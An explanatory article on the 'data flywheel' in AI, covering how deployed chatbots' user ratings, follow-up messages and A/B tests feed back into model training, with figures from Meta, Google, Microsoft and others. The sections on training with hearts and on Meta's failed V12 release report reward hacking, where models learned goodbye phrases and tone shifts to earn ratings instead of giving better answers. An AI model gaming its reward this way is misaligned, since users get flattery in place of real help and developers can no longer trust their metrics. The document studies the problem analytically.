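# The data flywheel in frontier AI: what wide deployment gives back to model training

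## What is a data flywheel, and what does it consist of in AI?

A data flywheel is a loop in which people's use of a product produces data, the developer uses the data to improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. The name comes from a heavy wheel that is hard to start and, once moving, hard to stop. In artificial intelligence, the product is usually a large language model, a system that generates text and increasingly operates software. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta offer these models to the public through assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. They store records of conversations with the assistants and can train later models on some of them. Knowing how much this helps would make it easier to predict how fast the most capable models, called "frontier" models, will improve and which companies will build them.

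Definitions of a data flywheel vary slightly. *Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect*, an article in *Management Science*, describes a loop in which customers adopt a machine-learning product, their data go back to the algorithm, the product improves, and more customers adopt it. *Data Flywheel*, an NVIDIA page for business customers, gives a broader definition, in which the data include a firm's own documents and logs, and the aim is as much to lower running costs as to improve answers.

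Some engineers also use the term "data flywheel" for loops that don't involve users. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), about an agent that operates graphical interfaces, uses it for a cycle in which the latest model generates new attempts at tasks, and the developers filter those attempts and use them to train the model further. This may well improve a model, but a company could do it without releasing the model, so it has no bearing on what deployment gives back.

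### Once round the loop

NVIDIA ran a small version of the loop on NVInfo, a chatbot that answers workplace questions such as how many vacation days the Canadian office gets. The first link, use, came from about 800 people a week, according to *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025). The second, signal, came from user ratings, with 729 thumbs up and 495 thumbs down. The developers traced 26 of the complaints to routing errors. The vacation question, for instance, had gone to the part of the system that handled holidays instead of the part that handled company policies. They attributed roughly another 16 to bad rephrasing of the question.

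Until then, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's openly available model, had done the routing and rephrasing. The developers then fine-tuned much smaller Llama models, meaning they continued training them on a narrow set of examples. This used little of the feedback, because 453 of the 495 complaints fell outside both categories.

The fourth link is a better model, and the fifth is more use. The fifth is the hardest to observe, especially with a workplace chatbot, whose users have few alternatives. For a company that sells to the public, more use comes partly by word of mouth. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the registration statement that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, filed before its stock-market listing. In the statement, the company describes individuals who try Claude on their own and then "seed adoption" at work. They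 can do this because the model is good, whether or not user conversations helped improve it.

### The older case: search engines

The idea predates chatbots. Search engines have improved by learning from clicks since the early 2000s, according to a Microsoft article on its Copilot assistant. If people who type a certain query keep skipping the first link and clicking the third, that is evidence that the third belongs higher, and the next person with that query gets a better page. Microsoft's engine Bing used such behaviour to improve its ranking and to personalize it, based on both the current session and a longer history. Search suits this kind of learning unusually well because users judge the results simply by using them, and many people type the same popular queries. Economists have studied how large an advantage this gave the biggest engine. Conversations with an assistant are messier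 because a request may run to paragraphs, nobody else may ever type it again, and there is no list of links to click.

### From text predictor to assistant

Where user data can enter depends on how developers build these models. The first stage is pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve the predictions. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions.

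Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant or agent. One part of it is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good example responses. Another part starts from preference pairs, each of which records which of two responses to the same request someone judged better. Comparing responses is easier than writing a good one from scratch, and people who would disagree about whether a response deserves six or seven out of ten can often agree on which of two they prefer.

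The developer then needs a way to get from a pile of pairs to a score for any response, including ones that no person has seen. That is the job of a reward model, a second model that takes a conversation and a response and outputs a single number, r. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

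If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The formula therefore predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the difference.

Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit the recorded choices. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the invented characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each pair of responses, Meta computed a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and adjusted the reward model to reduce it. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 lower, which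 leads to a stronger correction.

The last step gives the procedure its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces human raters, who could not keep up with the volume. At Meta, it also served as a proxy for engagement. The company wanted people to chat more, and developers could measure engagement after a release, but no formula connects a model's weights to engagement, so they could not calculate which way to adjust the weights. Because a reward model can be wrong, a language model can raise its score without getting better. Nie and colleagues guarded against this by checking each candidate with both the reward model used in training and a second preference model that compared two responses side by side.

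### Whose feedback?

Much of what is called "human feedback" comes from paid annotators rather than from users pressing buttons. Annotators compare and correct responses under written guidelines. A laboratory can hire them without having a public product, so this kind of feedback doesn't depend on deployment.

Meta's system divided the work between annotators and users. Annotators saw the character's description, the conversation so far and one or more candidate responses. They answered set questions, ranked pairs by how engaging they were, and rewrote bad responses. The developers threw out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the preference model would not learn to favour long or emoji-filled messages. These curated preferences supplied the main reward. Users supplied most of the conversations, along with other signals: a thumbs up, a "love" reaction, or a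 further message within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They ended up using only two, the thumbs up and the further message, to select training examples. They consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

An annotator has time and instructions but doesn't have the problem the user is trying to solve. Microsoft's researchers ran into this when they tried to predict whether Copilot users had given a thumbs up or a thumbs down. An openly available reward model scored 17.8 on weighted F1, a measure of accuracy on which a perfect classifier gets 100. The best method, which prompted GPT-4 with patterns drawn from users' own messages, scored 77.4. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the reward model wasn't built to classify user satisfaction, and GPT-4 scored 74.1 even without those patterns. Still,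 Microsoft plausibly attributes the reward model's low score to its training on other people's preferences, which can differ from those of the person in the chat.

So evidence for a data flywheel has to show that users add something a laboratory could not buy as easily, and the success of RLHF alone does not show this.

### Four things that deployment returns

People who discuss the flywheel often conflate four different returns from deployment. These returns have different substitutes and grow differently with the number of users, so each needs its own assessment.

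Most people think of the return from deployment as users' judgements of responses. In the chapter *Flywheel design space* of his short online book on publicly owned AI, *Data Flywheels and Public AI* (2025), computer scientist Nicholas Vincent sorts user contributions by type and by how much effort they take. Passive collection, such as recording how long a conversation lasted, takes the least. One-click ratings take slightly more. Corrections, written descriptions of an error and ideal answers composed by the user take much more, so presumably fewer people provide them. A judgement is explicit if the user gives it on purpose, and implicit if the developer infers it from behaviour such as rephrasing the question. Developers can also use annotators to judge responses in place of users.

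Developers can learn what people want from a sample of real requests, even if nobody rates the responses. This is hard to guess without users. Microsoft compared Copilot conversations with Bing searches and found that the conversations were generally more complex and more often about knowledge work. In Meta's loop, the requests were arguably the users' main contribution, though they needed a lot of processing. The developers filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and made sure that at least 10% of the sample were opening turns and that no single character accounted for more than 3%. A laboratory without users can write requests itself or have a model generate them, but it risks training for requests that real users don't make.

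Developers can also test new versions of a model on users. In an A/B test, the developer gives randomly chosen groups different versions and compares what they do. Meta ran such tests for seven days at a time, and seven of the eight models it released after the public launch beat the baseline on engagement. The eighth did not, although it had also passed the company's internal evaluation before release. Wide use also reveals things that nobody thought to test for. In its registration statement, as quoted by The New Republic, Anthropic warns investors that it may discover some capabilities only after it has deployed a model. Testing and discovery of this kind show the developer how a finished model performs, but do not necessarily produce training data. The benefit of extra users also shrinks as their number grows. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, so a laboratory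 with a hundred million users gets only a little more out of a simple A/B test than one with ten million.

Deployment also brings in money for compute, the processing power that training and serving require. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, describes a flywheel in which compute leads to better models, better models to wider adoption, adoption to revenue, and revenue to more compute. "The cycle compounds," she writes. By her figures, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue went from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. These figures don't establish whether compute drove revenue or revenue drove compute, and a company also buys compute with investors' money. More importantly, her loop doesn't include training on conversations, so it isn't evidence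 of a data flywheel.

The revenue from deployment is large enough to matter on its own. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to compute for training, research and internal use. Companies also earn revenue from customers whose data they don't use. Microsoft, for example, excluded paying enterprise customers' conversations from its Copilot research because it had promised them it would.

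### A strong claim and a weak one

Claims about the flywheel range from the nearly obvious to the very bold. The weak claim is that deployment helps somewhat, because a laboratory that learns from its users gets a better model than it otherwise would, at least for the things those users ask. The strong claim is that the loop compounds into a lasting lead, in which the laboratory with the most users gets the best model and so attracts still more users, until rivals cannot catch up. *The Data Flywheel Assumption* (2026), an engineering blog post, says that the typical start-up pitches the strong version to investors, with the loop ending in "an insurmountable competitive moat". The post accepts that compounding data advantages exist but argues that most teams have only "a log file", a costly store of records that has never improved their model.

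Suppose a laboratory gains 1,000 users over a rival, and the resulting improvement in its model attracts 100 more. Those 100 then bring in 10, and so on, until the lead settles at about 1,111. If each 1,000 new users instead brought in another 1,000, the lead would never stop growing. The loop gain is the ratio of new users in one round to new users in the round before, which is 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second. The weak claim requires only a gain above zero, while the strong claim requires the gain to stay close to 1 or higher as the easy improvements run out.

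A working data flywheel does not necessarily make its owner more profitable. *Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect* analyzes a two-period model in which a firm hires an outside provider to build its algorithm. Beyond a certain point, collecting more data per user can lower the firm's profit, because the extra data change the provider's incentive to put in effort. This result depends on the contract between the firm and the provider, so it does not apply to a laboratory that trains its own models.

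The two claims also need different evidence. An A/B test like Meta's compares a company's new model with its old one. A string of wins shows that the whole process, including paid annotation, made the product more engaging, which lends some support to the weak claim. The strong claim is about rivals, so supporting it would require showing that a laboratory with more users improves faster than one with fewer *because* of the data from those users, and that the improvement then attracts more users.

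## What signals do users leave, and how much do they tell?

Deliberate signals, such as a thumbs up, are easier to interpret than by-products of use, such as a rephrased request, but they are much rarer.

Companies keep most of their logs private, so outsiders rely heavily on two public collections. WildChat contains over a million conversations with ChatGPT, which researchers gathered by offering free access to people who agreed to share their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that Arena visitors come to test models, so their conversations are shorter and contain more strange or ill-defined tasks. WildChat is closer to ordinary use. Both collections are getting old. The answers in WildChat come from 2023 versions of GPT, and those in LMSYS-Chat-1M come mostly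 from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Many of the complaints in them may therefore concern mistakes that current models no longer make.

### Thumbs and hearts

A thumbs up or a heart records that a user liked one response enough to mark it. In Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, users can hold a finger on a response and choose a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they do this for about 0.1% of the model's messages.

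Programmers at Google gave ratings slightly more often. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from Google's internal coding assistant, using a random sample of 372 people who had each made more than ten requests. These users rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues think developers have little reason to interrupt their work to press a button.

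There seems to be no published figure for how often ChatGPT users rate answers, but a rough estimate is possible. A sample of one in 10,000 conversations from June 2024 to June 2025 contained about 60,000 rated answers to which the user then replied, which implies about 600 million across all conversations. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University overview, puts daily volume at over 2.5 billion messages. If users had sent 2.5 billion every day for a year, the total would be about 900 billion and the rating rate about 0.07%. But daily volume grew more than fivefold over roughly that year, so the total was probably nearer half that and the rate nearer 0.13%. Including ratings on the last answer of a conversation, which the sample left out, would raise the rate slightly.

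About 86% of those ChatGPT ratings were thumbs up. The share of all answers that users liked could be higher or lower, because the few people who rate answers may differ from everyone else, and they choose when to rate. On Meta AI, hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Users also rarely reward a refusal, even a correct one. A model trained to predict hearts was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones.

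A missing heart is even harder to interpret. If 99.9% of messages get no heart, most are presumably fine, so labeling them all "not loved" mixes good answers with bad ones.

### A choice between two answers

Some assistants occasionally show two answers to the same request and ask which is better. One click then produces a preference pair, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only a single answer. Chatbot Arena is built for these comparisons. Its users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and rank them.

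How often users choose between two answers depends mainly on how often the company asks them to, so the rate can't be meaningfully compared with the 0.1% for hearts. The data also don't show whether both answers were good or both were bad. Users who can't check the facts have to judge by something else, such as tone or length.

### Complaints and rephrased requests

People also give feedback as they continue the conversation. Someone who asks the assistant to label the y-axis of a plot is implying that the first version lacked a label. Liu and colleagues sort such negative feedback into four types, taken from earlier work by Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues. The user may rephrase the request, point out a mistake, point out a mistake and explain how to fix it, or ask for missing information. A correction with an explanation is the most useful of these to a developer because it shows where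 the error is and how to fix it, while a thumbs down shows neither.

Users give feedback in follow-up messages far more often than they give ratings. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations. First requests made up 27.07% of the messages and new requests 40.40%. Another 26.51% were renewed attempts with feedback, in which the user refined the request or commented on the answer. A further 4.77% repeated the request without adding anything, and 1.25% were praise. The renewed attempts with feedback averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for first requests, and made up 83.15% of user messages after the fifth turn.

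*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure from the same collection. It used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to classify a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% expressed no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

| Signal | Where | Rate | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Meta AI | about 0.1% | the model's messages | Han and colleagues |
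| Thumb up or down | Google's coding assistant | 0.6% | all turns | Nam and colleagues |
| Positive or negative wording | Google's coding assistant | about 8% | all turns | Nam and colleagues |
| Renewed attempt with feedback | WildChat | 26.51% | all user messages | Jin and colleagues |
| Praise | WildChat | 1.25% | all user messages | Jin and colleagues |
| Explicit negative feedback | WildChat | 17% | follow-up messages | Peng and colleagues |
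| Explicit positive feedback | WildChat | 1% | follow-up messages | Peng and colleagues |

The disagreement is larger than it first appears because Jin and colleagues include first requests in their total, and these cannot contain feedback on an earlier answer. Renewed attempts with feedback make up 26.51% of all their messages but about 36% when first requests are excluded, roughly twice the 17% that Peng and colleagues found. The remaining gap probably comes from the definitions and the classifiers. Jin and colleagues count any refinement or added clarification, while Peng and colleagues look for an explicit reaction to the answer. A request to shorten a draft email clearly fits the first definition but may not fit the second.

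Liu and colleagues labelled messages by hand and found much more feedback. In 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards. These conversations were longer than most, though, averaging about six user messages each. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, but the earlier study had already found feedback somewhere in each of those conversations. Neither sample gives a good estimate for ordinary traffic.

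The studies do agree that written praise is rare. At Google, too, only about 1% of messages contain praise, while about 7% contain negative wording. ChatGPT's feedback buttons show the reverse pattern, with mostly positive ratings. Nam and colleagues suggest that written praise is rarer than complaints because users may need to complain to get a better answer, whereas praise usually isn't necessary. If a developer combined written feedback with button ratings without adjusting for this difference, the results would reflect how the feedback was collected as much as how well the model performed.

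Automatic classifiers also mislabel these messages. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every turn of their hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Google got better results, with automatic labels matching human ones in 75% of a balanced sample and in 85% of the messages that people had judged negative. But the researchers first had to separate out error logs that developers had pasted in, because the classifier often mislabelled them as anger.

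Some reactions are ambiguous even to a careful reader. The labelling instructions in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) allow a score only when the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. They treat sarcasm, silence, thanks for the effort and moving on without comment as unclear. This is cautious, but it discards some real complaints. Microsoft found that Copilot users who run into a mistake often switch topics, which most schemes would record as a new request.

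Users may also praise a response before they come to regret using it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, describes users who said things like "perfect" when they accepted messages the model had drafted for them. In about 50 cases, users sent such drafts to partners or relatives, and many later said they regretted it. Such cases were very rare, but the study could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. A developer who relies on chat logs has the same problem.

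### Edited code, further messages and return visits

The remaining signals require no comment from the user. In code completion, the assistant proposes a few lines and the programmer accepts or ignores them, so every suggestion produces a signal. Later edits add to it, since a programmer who accepts ten lines and then deletes eight was probably not satisfied. Nam and colleagues consider the acceptance rate useful for completion but unsuitable for chat, where people may read an explanation without accepting anything. Even for completion, the acceptance rate favours short, obvious suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. Some companies use acceptance directly as a reward in training.

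Continuing a conversation is harder to interpret. Meta treated another message from the user as a sign that its chat characters were doing well, which may make sense for characters meant to keep people company. In Google's coding assistant, conversations with negative wording lasted about ten turns, compared with about six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. Programmers were staying because the problem wasn't solved. Stopping is just as ambiguous, because the user may have found the answer or given up.

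A return visit comes closest to what a company cares about, but it is the hardest signal to trace to a particular answer. Han and colleagues checked whether new Meta AI users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. After controlling for the number of prompts each person sent on the first day and other factors, they found that the odds of staying were 8% higher when the share of first-day responses with a heart was ten percentage points higher. For someone with an even chance of staying, that is the difference between 50% and about 52%. The same increase in the share with a thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share with a thumbs down with 7% lower odds. Keen users may press more buttons and also come back more often, so the hearts need not reflect better answers.

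At Google, the tone of a developer's messages over four weeks was also only weakly correlated with whether they used the assistant at all in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, or about 2% of the variation. People keep or drop a tool for many reasons, such as a change of project. When someone leaves, the company finds out weeks later and doesn't learn which answer was to blame.

### How much traffic does a training set need?

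Hearts are so rare that only a very large product can collect many of them. Han and colleagues trained their model to predict hearts on a million examples, of which 100,000 had received one. At a rate of 0.1%, this requires

100,000 / 0.001 = 100,000,000 messages.

A random million messages would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers deliberately oversampled them. ChatGPT, at 2.5 billion messages a day, handles 100 million in about an hour, while a product with a million messages a day would take over three months.

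A huge user base seems to matter much less for written feedback than for hearts. At the rates Jin and colleagues measured, a laboratory could collect 100,000 renewed attempts with feedback from only about 377,000 user messages, which the smaller product would receive in roughly nine hours. Collecting 100,000 messages with praise would take 8 million. These counts are before filtering, and a laboratory that wants feedback on rare subjects needs many more messages. Still, WildChat gathered over a million conversations without a popular assistant of its own.

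### What can a model learn from praise and complaints?

Even plentiful feedback is of little help if it is misleading. Liu and colleagues tested for this by looking at the requests that came before the feedback. From each collection, they used their automatic classifier to select 1,000 requests that led to positive feedback and 1,000 that led to negative feedback, and they took another 1,000 at random. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read examples, they found that users often praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users praised the model to encourage it to break its safety rules.

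This is a reason not to treat all praise as a reward, but it doesn't show that most praise is bad. The difference in toxicity was small, and in WildChat the praised requests were also of slightly higher quality than random ones. The classifier was also weak. In the hand-labelled test, only about a quarter of the messages it labelled positive were actually positive. Refusals explained little of the negative feedback. They made up less than 3% of responses, and the share was about the same whether or not the user complained.

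Liu and colleagues then tried using the complaints to train models. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write a replacement for each response that a user had complained about. In one version it was given only the original request, and in the other it was also given the first response and the complaint. As a control, it rewrote responses from randomly chosen conversations. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 rewritten responses at a time, and used GPT-4 to grade the results on two benchmarks. MTBench has 80 short two-turn questions written by people, and WildBench has real user requests that are about five times as long.

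The table gives Vicuna's scores after training on responses from WildChat. The two benchmarks use different scales.

| Training data | MTBench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Random conversations, rewritten from the request | 6.19 | 28.74 |
| Conversations with complaints, rewritten from the request | 6.38 | 27.97 |
| Conversations with complaints, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.38 |

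Rewrites that used the complaint gave the best result on MTBench and the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than before training. Mistral improved greatly on both benchmarks with every type of rewrite. On WildBench, it too did best with random conversations (56.16) and much worse with rewrites that used the complaint (31.80). Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating a stronger model, which a laboratory can do without users. A simpler method, which encouraged responses users had praised and discouraged those they had complained about, had mixed results and lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

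Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Targeted corrections may help only with easier tasks, or the complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is harmful when the request is already detailed and clear. Another comparison suggests that using the complaint didn't improve the rewrites themselves. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, rewrites that used the complaint beat those that didn't only 48% of the time, even though the reward model judging them was given the complaint.

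*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) takes the more favourable view that users notice things a model would miss. It has a model revise responses in two ways, once with the user's comment and once from the conversation alone. This is the right comparison for a data flywheel, because a laboratory can get criticism from a strong model without deploying anything.

Peng and colleagues had more success with the same WildChat logs by using the feedback to train a judge. They sorted follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction and discarded the ambiguous ones, leaving about 186,000 examples. They compared the resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model, WildReward, with eight conventional ones. On a test in which superficial features such as style and length can mislead the judge, WildReward scored 69.7% and the next best model 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general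 test, it scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight. WildReward did well on factual answers, whereas Meta's heart predictor did poorly. Peng and colleagues attribute WildReward's strength there to users objecting when an answer is long but wrong, an objection they can't express with a heart.

WildReward still needed corrected labels for refusals. Users complain when a model declines a request, even if it was right to do so, and another model, gpt-oss-120b, identified 572 such complaints for correction. Without those corrections, a smaller version of WildReward preferred the refusal in only 28.5% of the cases where refusing was right, compared with 90.4% with them. The corrections also reduced how often it preferred the helpful answer to harmless requests, from 97.0% to 72.0%, which the researchers don't discuss. These 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, therefore largely determined how WildReward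 treated refusals.

Peng and colleagues also found that, among training sets of the same size, those from ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models. A laboratory could get some of this variety by hiring more annotators, but a public product gets it through ordinary use.

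## How do user signals become a better model?

The best-documented way to learn from users is to train on their conversations in batches. A developer collects conversations for some weeks, turns some of them into training data, trains a new version of the model, tests it and releases it. Conversations with the new version then supply the next batch.

Anthropic ran an early form of this cycle in 2022, with paid crowdworkers in place of users. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating the reward model and the assistant about once a week, then having the crowdworkers choose between pairs of the new assistant's responses. This improved both the assistant and the data. As the responses got better, the crowdworkers increasingly chose between good and very good ones, and the reward model could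 learn the difference. That year, Meta also put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, on a public web page so that later versions could learn from ordinary visitors. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) calls this "continual learning", but explains in a footnote that Meta would train in successive large batches and would not update the model during use.

Not everything users send a chatbot is good training data. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes over 353,000 conversations that users had with BlenderBot 3 and 155,000 pieces of their feedback. About 30% of participants tried to trick the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. Crowdworkers who checked a sample of the feedback rated 89.7% of the responses that users had liked as good, but also 82.5% of those with no feedback, so a thumbs up added little information. Negative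 feedback was more informative but often wrong, since the crowdworkers approved of 53.2% of the responses that users had flagged as nonsensical. Xu and colleagues therefore trained their reward model on both the crowdworkers' labels and the users' feedback. The updated chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the users, because the paid labels went into the same reward model.

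### Training a model to earn hearts

Two years later, Han and colleagues at Meta put users' reactions directly into the reward, an approach they call Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback. They used their classifier for hearts, which estimates the probability that a user will give the assistant's latest response a heart, based on that response and up to ten turns of the conversation. On conversations later than its training data, it ranked a response with a heart above one without about 85% of the time.

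Each heart belongs to a different conversation, so hearts don't form preference pairs. To measure how much this matters, the researchers took a public set of Anthropic's preference pairs, kept one response from each pair at random and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses was about 3% less accurate at choosing the better of two responses than one trained on the full pairs. The gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples, which is encouraging for a company that has many one-click ratings and few comparisons.

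The classifier was also good at predicting how users would react to different versions of a model. Han and colleagues used it to score the responses of ten versions of Meta's chat model to the same 10,000 requests. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts, which Meta had measured when it tested those versions on users. A developer could therefore reject a version that users would like less before any of them saw it. But Meta hadn't trained any of the ten to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the predictions remain reliable once a model is trained to score well on the classifier.

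The researchers then trained a model this way. They started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The first two had been trained on annotators' judgements. For each request, the model wrote four responses, and the training algorithm moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The researchers trained three versions, keeping the weights on helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 and varying only the weight on hearts. Meta then tested the three versions on randomly assigned users.

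| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate among live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is solid, but the 9.7% gain is less certain. With a million prompts per model and hearts on about 0.1% of the baseline's responses, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts and the moderate model about 1,097. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate model's gain runs from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats prompts as independent when one person may send many.

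Han and colleagues describe the aggressive model's loss of helpfulness as 16%, but the percentage means little because reward scores have no natural zero. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a better idea of the size. The aggressive model's difference of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time. The moderate model's difference of 0.07 implies just under 52%.

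The aggressive model also learned to say goodbye as a shortcut to hearts, since people often give one when they say goodbye. It used phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", and when a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but they didn't test this.

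The goodbyes can't explain most of the extra hearts, though. Even if messages with "bye" got hearts at twice the usual rate, having "bye" in an extra 2% of messages would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. The rest probably came from a change in tone, as the responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

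The classifier remained fairly accurate. Between the baseline and the aggressive model, the probability it gave to a heart rose by 33%, and the real rate rose by 28%. In many other cases of reward hacking, a faulty reward model gives high scores to responses that people don't like. Here, users did give more hearts, but a heart was a poor measure of whether they had received a better answer.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

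Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's chat characters, based the reward mainly on annotators' preferences. They built 15 versions of their model, the first seven before the public launch in July 2024. The model was already improving before launch, with human judges preferring version 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 37.4% of comparisons and version 7 in 46.2%. Apart from small tests on users, this progress came from internal testers and paid annotators.

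After the launch, Meta had millions of real conversations, which it used mainly as a source of requests. It built a training set from each batch of filtered conversations by rejection sampling. One of Meta's models wrote several new replies to the user's latest message, and the reward model scored them. If the best reply passed a threshold, it became an example for the public model to imitate. Some of the models that wrote replies had 405 billion parameters, while the public model had 70 billion to keep running costs down.

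In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model also wrote new replies to real conversations. Meta focused on conversations where the scores of the model's possible replies varied most, since these had the most room for improvement. Choosing conversations with the lowest average scores worked badly because long conversations scored low regardless of the quality of the replies. As a result, role-play and romance ended up with four times their proper share.

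This use of traffic depends on the traffic being recent. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on requests from users of the latest version and one on requests from users of earlier versions. In a live test, users of the copy trained on recent requests were active on 1.6% more days of the test week on average (breadth), and activity per active user was 10.6% higher (depth). The result is some of the best evidence that a developer gains from keeping a model in public use rather than collecting one large set of logs. But it compares new requests with old ones, so it doesn't show how well Meta could have done with requests written by annotators or by another model.

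Annotators' judgements went out of date too. A reward model trained on comparisons up to mid-November 2024 agreed with annotators on 61.9% of a batch from late December, where guessing would give 50%. After also training on the new batch, it agreed on 74.2%. Meta therefore had to keep paying for new annotations alongside the free user traffic.

The table shows the eight public releases. The first two columns of figures give the change in engagement in a seven-day A/B test. The last two show how often the reward model preferred the new version to the previous one, on requests from users and from internal testers.

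| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred on user requests | Preferred on internal requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
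| V15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of these as improvements in both breadth and depth. That is slightly generous, because V8's breadth fell and its changes in breadth and depth were both within the margin of error. The gains of V11, V13 and V14 are much too large to be due to chance.

User data was only one possible cause of these gains. Meta also made three changes that a competitor could copy without having any of Meta's users. V9 let users ask for pictures, and in a separate test that feature raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as V9's whole gain. V10 let the model decide when to send a picture, which Nie and colleagues consider the main reason for that version's gain. Changing the training algorithm raised breadth by 1.5% in a separate test.

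The improvement was also narrow. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the Llama model that Meta started from scored 86.0%, V7 scored 66.6% and V14 scored 55.8%. This was not a failure of the project, since Meta was not trying to make its characters better at programming, but it does mean that engagement could grow for years without the model becoming more capable in general.

### The release that failed

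Before release, the reward model strongly favoured V12's responses to user requests. Once V12 was live, breadth didn't change and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that they had trained V12 too hard against the reward model, pushing it towards unusual responses that the reward model could not score reliably. They now aim for a preference rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

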